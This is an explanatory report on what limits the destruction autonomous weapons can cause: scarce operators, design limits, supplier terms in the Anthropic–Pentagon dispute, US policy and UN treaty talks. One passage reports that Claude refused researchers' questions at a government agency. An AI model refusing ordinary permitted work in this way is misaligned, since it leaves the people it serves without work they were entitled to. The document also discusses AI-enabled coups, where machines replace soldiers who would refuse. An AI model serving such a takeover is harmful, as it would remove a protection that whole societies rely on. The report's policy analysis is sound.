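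At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could do it in less than a day, so human attention would barely limit the number of approvals. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those names would have been wrong, and a reviewer who checked only a person's sex would have missed nearly all the errors among men.

A person who approves attacks at that speed may still be blamed for them. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, studies people who supervise drone swarms, mainly in disaster response. He warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree, and that blame then tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Fear of punishment would then affect a junior operator but not the commander who set the pace. Conscience may also cause suffering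 without preventing an attack. *Conscientious Centaurs* argues that soldiers who work closely with autonomous machines may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from taking part in something they believe was wrong.

### Does an army need willing soldiers?

Governments have usually needed the cooperation of many people to seize power or kill on a large scale. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need has protected societies, and that machines able to replace soldiers could remove that protection.

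Some history supports this argument. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet Union, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army sent the troops in under other officers and killed at least several hundred people.

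Many people also take part when they could refuse. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, in occupied Poland, offered to excuse men who felt unable to shoot Jewish civilians. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. He estimated that 10–20% of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that AI-enabled weapons could make killing more systematic, and cites colonial wars and genocides as earlier examples of systematic violence. Those examples also show that organisations could overcome people's restraint without autonomous weapons.

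Autonomy removes a strong protection only where many soldiers would have refused to attack. Suppose a commander wants to attack a crowd with 100 drones and has 100 soldiers, 90% of whom would refuse. If each drone needs a pilot, he can launch about ten. If the drones are autonomous and one person can activate them all, he needs only one willing soldier to launch all 100. But if only 10% of the soldiers would refuse, he could already launch 90 piloted drones, and autonomy would add just ten.

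The number of people needed also affects secrecy. A commander who needs 100 pilots has to tell 100 people what he plans, and any of them might warn others. With autonomous weapons, he could tell only the few who activate them.

The main counterargument is that software could reject unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Like Arkin, Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed weapons with suitable controls could improve compliance with the laws of war. The threat of a court martial wouldn't deter software from disobeying, and every weapon can have the same rule. At Józefów, even a modest rule against shooting unarmed people would have stopped more of the killing than the men's consciences did.

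Software that checks targets may also help people who want to hold back. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for reasons to reject a target and for errors that human reviewers missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but neither the number of anomalies nor the false-alarm rate is public.

Software can reject an unlawful order only if it can recognise one. A rule against attacking schools would not have saved the school in Minab if the weapon had relied on a database that listed it as a naval facility. A government planning a massacre could likewise label its victims as combatants. The uniformity that makes software attractive is also a weakness, because whoever controls the software could remove the rule from every weapon at once. A commander who wants 100 pilots to obey an unlawful order,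 by contrast, has to persuade, deceive or threaten each of them.

### How strong a limit are operators?

The shortage of operators limits destruction more dependably than their conscience does, because it applies even to pilots who are willing to kill civilians. This limit matters most for an army that has more drones than its pilots can fly. An army that is short of drones, or loses most of them to defences, would gain much less from no longer needing pilots.

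Conscience limits killing more when an operation needs many people who know whom they are about to kill and can refuse without ruining their lives. A missile strike on coordinates from a database meets few of these conditions, even if a person approves every launch. An order to fire on protesters in the army's own capital may meet most of them, so replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could matter more in coups than in ordinary battles.

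Governments control many of these conditions. They can pick obedient units, punish refusal, hide what the target is or demand 1,000 strikes in a day. Operators can spoil a single attack or a hurried coup, but a government with months to replace or pressure them can usually find enough people who will obey.

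## What limits do designers and companies build in?

Designers can limit what a weapon does even when its operators make mistakes or want to cause more harm. For example, they can confine it to a marked area or make it switch off after an hour. Companies that supply software can also set conditions on how customers use it. Most of these limits are a form of restraint, but some take much longer to remove than others.

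### What each limit prevents

A geographic boundary keeps a weapon away from places where civilians live or friendly troops are. The weapon must be able to determine its position to stay inside. Suppose a drone is allowed to attack within a square ten kilometres wide, but jamming makes its position uncertain by one kilometre. To guarantee that it stays inside, it must keep a kilometre away from every edge, which leaves only 64% of the area.

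Time limits matter because an area can change after a commander has looked at it. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one enters is 12% within 15 minutes, 39% within an hour and 95% within six hours.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with moving targets. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The drones would have to search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation. A short time limit on the search would protect other vehicles but let the tanks escape.

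Designers can also restrict a weapon to certain types of target. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters. Its sensor detects radar signals, so it cannot find people on foot, although it can kill anyone standing beside a radar. A list of permitted targets in software gives weaker protection, because it works only if the software recognises objects correctly.

A weapon that fires only at permitted targets can still hit something else. In October 1989 an automatic gun on the American warship El Paso shot down a target drone during an exercise, then fired again at the falling wreck. Some of its shells hit the Iwo Jima, another American ship in the line of fire, and killed an officer.

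Designers can limit how long a weapon stays dangerous by making it deactivate itself. The 1907 rules on naval mines had the same aim. The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing landmines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000, so about 12 should have remained. In 2002 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 of these mines in one sector of Kuwait.

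### When the weapon loses its link

An operator who can abort an attack can spare a bus that drives into view at the last moment. But the abort order needs a radio link, which the enemy may jam, so designers have to decide what the weapon does if it loses the link.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 70. If the drones attack unless they receive an order to stop, all 100 can still attack, but nobody can recall the 70. If they attack only while they receive permission, the 70 do no harm, but the enemy has stopped most of the attack with a jammer. The second design is safer, but it gives up the main military benefit of autonomy. According to CSIS, most current drones and robots fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link.

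Terminal guidance is a compromise, because the weapon steers itself only after a person has chosen the target. Another compromise would let a weapon that has lost contact with its operator choose targets for a few minutes within a small area. The more jamming an army expects, the looser it will probably want these limits to be.

### How hard are the limits to remove?

The table ranks built-in limits from the easiest to the hardest to remove. The times are rough estimates.

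| Limit | What has to change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that a person must approve each attack | An order | Minutes |
| Condition in a supplier's contract | The contract, or the customer's willingness to obey it | Minutes to months |
| Software setting for area, time or target type | The software, followed by tests if the user is careful | Hours to weeks |
| Behaviour trained into an AI model | The model, which developers must retrain or replace | Weeks to months |
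| Firing circuit separate from the computer | The design of new weapons | Months to years |
| Short battery life, small warhead or narrow sensor | The weapon itself | Months to years |

Some weapons can operate autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, may be an example. It can recognise and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator had to approve each attack.

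For weapons like these, an order could turn a semi-autonomous force into an autonomous one, and outsiders might not notice. Just Security attributes the Altius's limit to its design as well as to standard procedures, so an order alone might not remove it. It also says that such policies often reflect technical problems, such as hacking and attacks on unintended targets. An army that gave such an order without solving those problems would get a less reliable weapon.

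Companies can remove software limits from products they have already sold. DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's civilian drones, used to block flights near American airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. Software updates cannot remove physical limits such as battery capacity, so an attack drone whose battery lasts 15 minutes still could not fly for an hour.

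In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell proposes that designers of remotely piloted weapons leave no physical connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuits. Software could then fly the weapon but not fire it. This is meant to stop people from turning piloted weapons into autonomous ones with a software change. For civilian drones, he suggests checks on buyers, software boundaries and hardware kill switches.

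The separation helps arms control, because an inspector can examine a circuit more easily than millions of lines of code. It suits guns and bombs better than drones that explode on impact, because whatever steers such a drone also determines what it hits. It also conflicts with military need. A weapon that can fire only on a live signal from its pilot is useless once the enemy jams the signal. The proposal would do little to restrain a state that wants autonomous weapons, since the state could order weapons without the separation. Russell also sees no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons at home.

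### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded about 14 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon that a computer could aim at aircraft. It swung round and fired towards neighbouring guns.

The military's board of inquiry blamed the deaths on a mechanical failure. In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, said that a small spring pin had sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and motor control. Early reports had suggested a software fault, and people still cite the deaths as a case of a robot attacking its crew.

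The accident shows that a limit can fail when the part it depends on breaks. It is poor evidence about how weapons choose targets, because the gun did not mistake the soldiers for aircraft, and better target recognition would not have helped. A solid stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other guns might have saved the soldiers, whichever part had broken.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

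American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some uses it forbade other customers, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

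In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Hegseth met the company on 24 February. He called its concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private production, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

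Anthropic's chief executive refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. His objection was thus largely technical, and Anthropic might supply the software if engineers made it reliable enough and the government provided proper oversight. He also objected to mass surveillance, for reasons that do not depend on how well the model works.

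On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower, covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

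The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two laws' definitions.

| Law | Who might cause the risk | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement law first passed in 2010 | An "adversary" | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Label unlawful; permanent injunction |
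| Supply chain security law of 2018 | "Any person" | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | Label lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had first argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, but it later backed away from the claim that the company could access models already in use.

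The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California viewed both events differently. In the first case, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the second, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

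According to Mondaq, the majority was concerned not only about Anthropic's contract but also that the way the company trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if it never changed the model again. Training can therefore be a stronger limit than a contract, because a customer that ignores a contract clause still cannot order the model to stop refusing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law stays in force.

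The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much wider restrictions than the two Anthropic describes.

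### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces are used, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove a company head who sets limits they dislike the way they can remove a president. A company might also change its limits for commercial reasons or apply them more strictly to a government it opposes.

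Critics also object to company limits on practical grounds. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Nobody could do that in the 220 seconds available to intercept a Hwasong-15 missile. The Pentagon also feared that soldiers might die if a model refused instructions during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and keeps control over lawful uses. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its weapons, to protect it from "CEO-level decisions".

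These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon is free to choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. The company went to court over the penalty for refusing.

The democratic argument also does not require "any lawful use", because Congress is elected too and could write limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June a Senate committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or stop them. Congress may not pass it. Without such a law, "any lawful use" leaves many of the limits to policies that the Pentagon writes for itself.

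### What other companies allow

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The published extract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by relaxing its own policy, without changing the contract.

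OpenAI also said that its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons. This is a firmer limit, because a drone that has lost its link cannot reach a model in a data centre. A model could still choose targets before launch. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

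OpenAI used to be stricter. Its general terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting project. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI.

Other firms advertise autonomy. STM, a Turkish company, described its Kargu drone as capable of an "autonomous hit", according to Russell. In 2021 a United Nations report suggested that Kargus might have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a link to an operator. STM then disputed that the drone was fully autonomous, and it says a human operator carries out the strikes. Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win orders, so neither advertisements nor denials are reliable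 evidence of what a weapon can do.

### Can one company's refusal limit destruction?

Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir took over much of the work, and American planners later used the system in the war with Iran. Google's withdrawal may also have changed how quickly the software was built.

Refusals become much less effective as the number of suppliers grows. If each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing, a government with one possible supplier has a 50% chance of going without, while a government with five that decide independently has about a 3% chance. Real companies do not decide independently, and the penalty for Anthropic may make others less willing to refuse. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made this argument to the appeals court.

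Anthropic's refusal probably has little direct effect on how much autonomous weapons can destroy. Russia's V2U, for example, needs no large language model from an American company. Language models matter more for analysing intelligence and planning attacks. If the supplier that withdraws has the most reliable model, its replacement could make more mistakes in that work and increase accidental harm.

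A supplier has more power when its customers have no good alternative. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with drone boats steered through Starlink. Elon Musk refused to switch on the service there, saying SpaceX would otherwise be complicit in a major act of war, and the attack failed. Ukrainian drone boats attacked the fleet at Sevastopol the following month, so his refusal delayed an attack by only a few weeks. The episode also supports the Pentagon's complaint, because one businessman had decided whether an elected government could carry out an attack in its own defence.

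## What do governments forbid, and what are they loosening?

Companies can refuse to supply a weapon, but governments decide whether it is legal. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them, and some governments have added their own rules. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, and President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite them.

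### What the laws of war already require

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out the three duties that matter most in choosing targets. Some states that never joined it, including the United States, accept the basic duties.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
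- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. They must call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties fall on people, so a commander must largely meet them before activating an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to protect civilians as the law requires.

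Software cannot reliably apply the rule of distinction when it cannot tell whose lorry it has found or whether a soldier is surrendering. Proportionality may be even harder for software, because it depends on what an attack would achieve. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy fuel lorries before a battle. Destroying the first few may justify some risk to bystanders, because the enemy needs the fuel to attack. If the enemy has given up the attack by the time the last drone finds a lorry, destroying it gains almost nothing, and the same risk may be illegal. The drone would have to track the course of the battle to detect that change.

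The commander also has to decide whether to weigh the risk to civilians for each strike separately or for all 20 together. If each strike has a 5% chance of killing one civilian, he might accept that risk to destroy a single lorry. Over all 20 strikes, an average of one civilian would die, and the chance of at least one death is about 64%.

The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet when a weapon has lost contact with its operator. A commander could argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and that nobody could have recalled the weapon. A prosecutor might reply that the commander made recall impossible by choosing that weapon.

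Even perfect obedience to these rules would not cap the total destruction, because the laws of war restrict whom and what an army may attack but set no maximum number of enemy soldiers it may kill. An army whose autonomous weapons spared every civilian could lawfully kill enemy soldiers as fast as it found them, unless they surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

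The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets conditions for building and using them. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 American government paper calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ from weapon to weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement does not require manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target might therefore have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees a target before the weapon strikes it.

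The testing conditions are more specific. Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

Under US Department of Defense rules, many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical cases.

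| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Not needed |
| Supervised weapon that defends an unmanned boat against drones | Not needed |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Needed |
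| Drone that searches for enemy tanks and attacks them | Needed |
| Approved weapon with substantially different targets or software | Needed again |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on objects, so a gun that fires at people needs approval even if it defends a base.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since passed laws requiring the Pentagon to report any such waiver, and to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

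A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that some teams do not follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors questioned ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

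Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance, so a team that ignores them does not necessarily break the directive. But a rule that depends on expert staff becomes weaker if the department leaves their posts empty, even if its wording stays the same.

### The revision and the secret targeting doctrine

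On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without making it public.

The memorandum could support either looser or fairly strict rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it "as needed". A strict reading would exclude a drone that nobody can contact after launch. An official who wanted such a drone could argue that it needed no correction, or that its built-in time limit was enough.

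A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He warned that after an accident, an allied country might bar American forces from its bases or airspace. An enemy might also manipulate a hastily tested weapon to cause such an accident. These risks give the Pentagon a military reason, apart from protecting civilians, to keep testing weapons carefully.

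In April, the Pentagon had already changed its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but the military is expected to move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that fast-moving wars and enemy progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

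The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for following the laws of war. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The new edition includes more guidance on reducing civilian harm, although Hegseth had cut most of the staff who specialised in that work.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present and the disputed passages concern the future, so the statement does not directly contradict the doctrine. Its accuracy also depends on what counts as "critical" and as "AI". For decades, automatic guns on American warships, like the one that hit the Iwo Jima in 1989, have been able to select and fire at incoming missiles,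 though the Pentagon may not regard their software as AI.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic weapons on 30 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a four-star officer will lead the command, which will join 11 existing ones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon aims for it to begin operations on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to recommend a commander to Trump by 7 January.

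The president can create the command under existing law, but he must notify Congress, and the Senate must confirm the commander. The wider powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review. The officials planning the command wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

The command would not by itself remove any of the directive's conditions. Its main task is to help the armed forces obtain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, though people may still pilot many of them. The United States has bought far fewer attack drones than Ukraine, and the command will weaken that technical limit if it succeeds. Any later change to the rules would then matter more, because it would apply to many more weapons.

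### What Congress might require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law that would turn parts of the directive into legal requirements. Liang lists several that go further than the directive's general wording:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe that enables manual control.
- The department must keep records of how the weapon selected its targets.
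- A central database must record failures and near misses.

Some of these requirements would be hard to apply to an attack drone that loses its link and destroys itself on impact. Nobody could take manual control of it, and the explosion might destroy any record on board. If officials interpreted the requirements strictly, the law would restrict autonomous weapons much more than the directive does.

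The draft also endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang says it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the Senate rules. If passed, they would be harder to withdraw than the directive, which the Pentagon can revise without a vote.

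### Russia, China and Ukraine

In papers for the Geneva experts, Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It has also defined lethal autonomous weapons to exclude munitions. A drone that explodes on impact might count as a munition, so Russia could claim that the V2U is not an autonomous weapon. Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

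China says it supports a ban, but its definition covers very few weapons. Its 2018 paper for the experts listed five features of the weapons that concern it: they are lethal, they act without any human involvement, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to do things people did not expect. In 2022 China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and treated those that people can halt as acceptable. Later V2Us apparently had no radio link, so nobody could stop them after launch. But nothing suggests that they learned in flight, so the Chinese ban might not cover even them. In 2018 Chinese diplomats also said they wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development.

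Ukraine has endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, states should test systems carefully, train operators and have a way to switch systems off. It is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapon. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024. Its official position therefore allows it to develop weapons that choose their own targets, as it was reportedly doing in Crimea in 2026.

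### The talks in Geneva and New York

The CCW experts' report of September 2026 contains a working characterization of autonomous weapons and, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), "elements for an instrument", meaning possible contents of an agreement. The experts reached consensus on these elements partly by leaving open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. 163 states, about 84% of United Nations members, backed it, but such a vote cannot force any state to negotiate.

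The CCW's members met in Geneva the following month. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts their number at 128 states. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia oppose binding rules, and that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

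The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend a legal form. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

Even if the experts recommend binding rules in 2028, those rules will take time to come into force. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers came into force almost three years after states adopted it. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031, and only for countries that joined it.

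Supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly. In 1996 the CCW agreed only to restrict landmines, so governments that wanted a full ban on antipersonnel mines negotiated one outside it the next year. Their treaty was much stronger, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Should there be a treaty?

Campaigners want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. A gun that shoots down missiles under human supervision could remain legal under either proposal.

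One argument for such a treaty is that a specific rule would be easier to teach and enforce than a general duty. Whether a weapon was built to attack people is a narrower question, and less open to dispute, than whether a commander exercised "appropriate" judgement, although investigators would still need to examine the weapon's software.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots also want governments to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The United Nations human rights office warns that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could more easily obtain weapons that target people. A treaty might reduce that risk by limiting mass production, though it would not stop somebody from modifying a civilian drone at home.

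Opponents say the existing laws of war are sufficient. The American government also argued in 2018 that automatic target recognition could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, in which case a broad ban could lead to more deaths. That may be true of future software, but the V2U's record and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia provide little evidence for it so far. The argument is also a poor reason to keep weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

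A more practical objection is that the states most likely to obey a treaty may not be the ones that cause the most harm. American officials have said they may have to develop autonomous weapons if their competitors do. Supporters could seek a treaty that every major power would accept, but its text might be as flexible as the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

A treaty can still influence states outside it. For more than two decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used almost no antipersonnel mines, although it refused to join the treaty banning them. But in 2024, when the need seemed urgent, it began sending such mines to Ukraine.

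### Why one ban held and another is weakening

In October 1995, states adopted the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. That month the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could have damaged eyes. A Chinese company had recently advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. There is no public evidence that any army has used such weapons on a large scale since then.

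Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They also had reason to fear that an enemy would blind their troops in return. The protocol has no inspectors, but doctors would probably notice if hundreds of soldiers arrived with the same burns on their retinas.

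Five countries that border Russia have left the 1997 landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid huge numbers of mines there, the five countries came to think that mines might help them slow an invasion. Russia was not a member of the treaty, so their own membership had never protected them from Russian mines.

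Members report their stocks and together have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so poor verification does not explain these departures. Finland alone destroyed about a million, so it has to buy or make new ones before it can use mines again.

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. More than 160 countries remain members, but the countries that left were those that most expected to need mines.

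| Condition that helps a ban last | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon has little military value | Yes | Less so once states feared invasion | No, especially where jamming is common |
| States fear that the enemy will reply in kind | Yes | Weakly, because Russia already used mines | Weakly in Ukraine, possibly more elsewhere |
| Others can check who obeys | Partly, from injuries | Mostly, from stocks and minefields | Poorly, because the difference may be in software |

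Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and other differences between them may matter. For example, states banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, while armies had already used mines for generations.

### Would states keep a ban on autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons meet these conditions poorly. They have the most military value when jamming is heavy. In the earlier example, jamming cut off 70 of 100 drones. If both armies obeyed a ban on attacking without a link, each could attack with only 30, but an army that cheated could attack with all 100. Each side would therefore want to cheat, or at least be ready in case the other did.

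Fear that an enemy would respond with the same weapons might restrain states that are not yet fighting, such as the United States and China. It has less effect in Ukraine, where Russia already uses the V2U and has reason to stop only if it wants Ukraine to hold back too.

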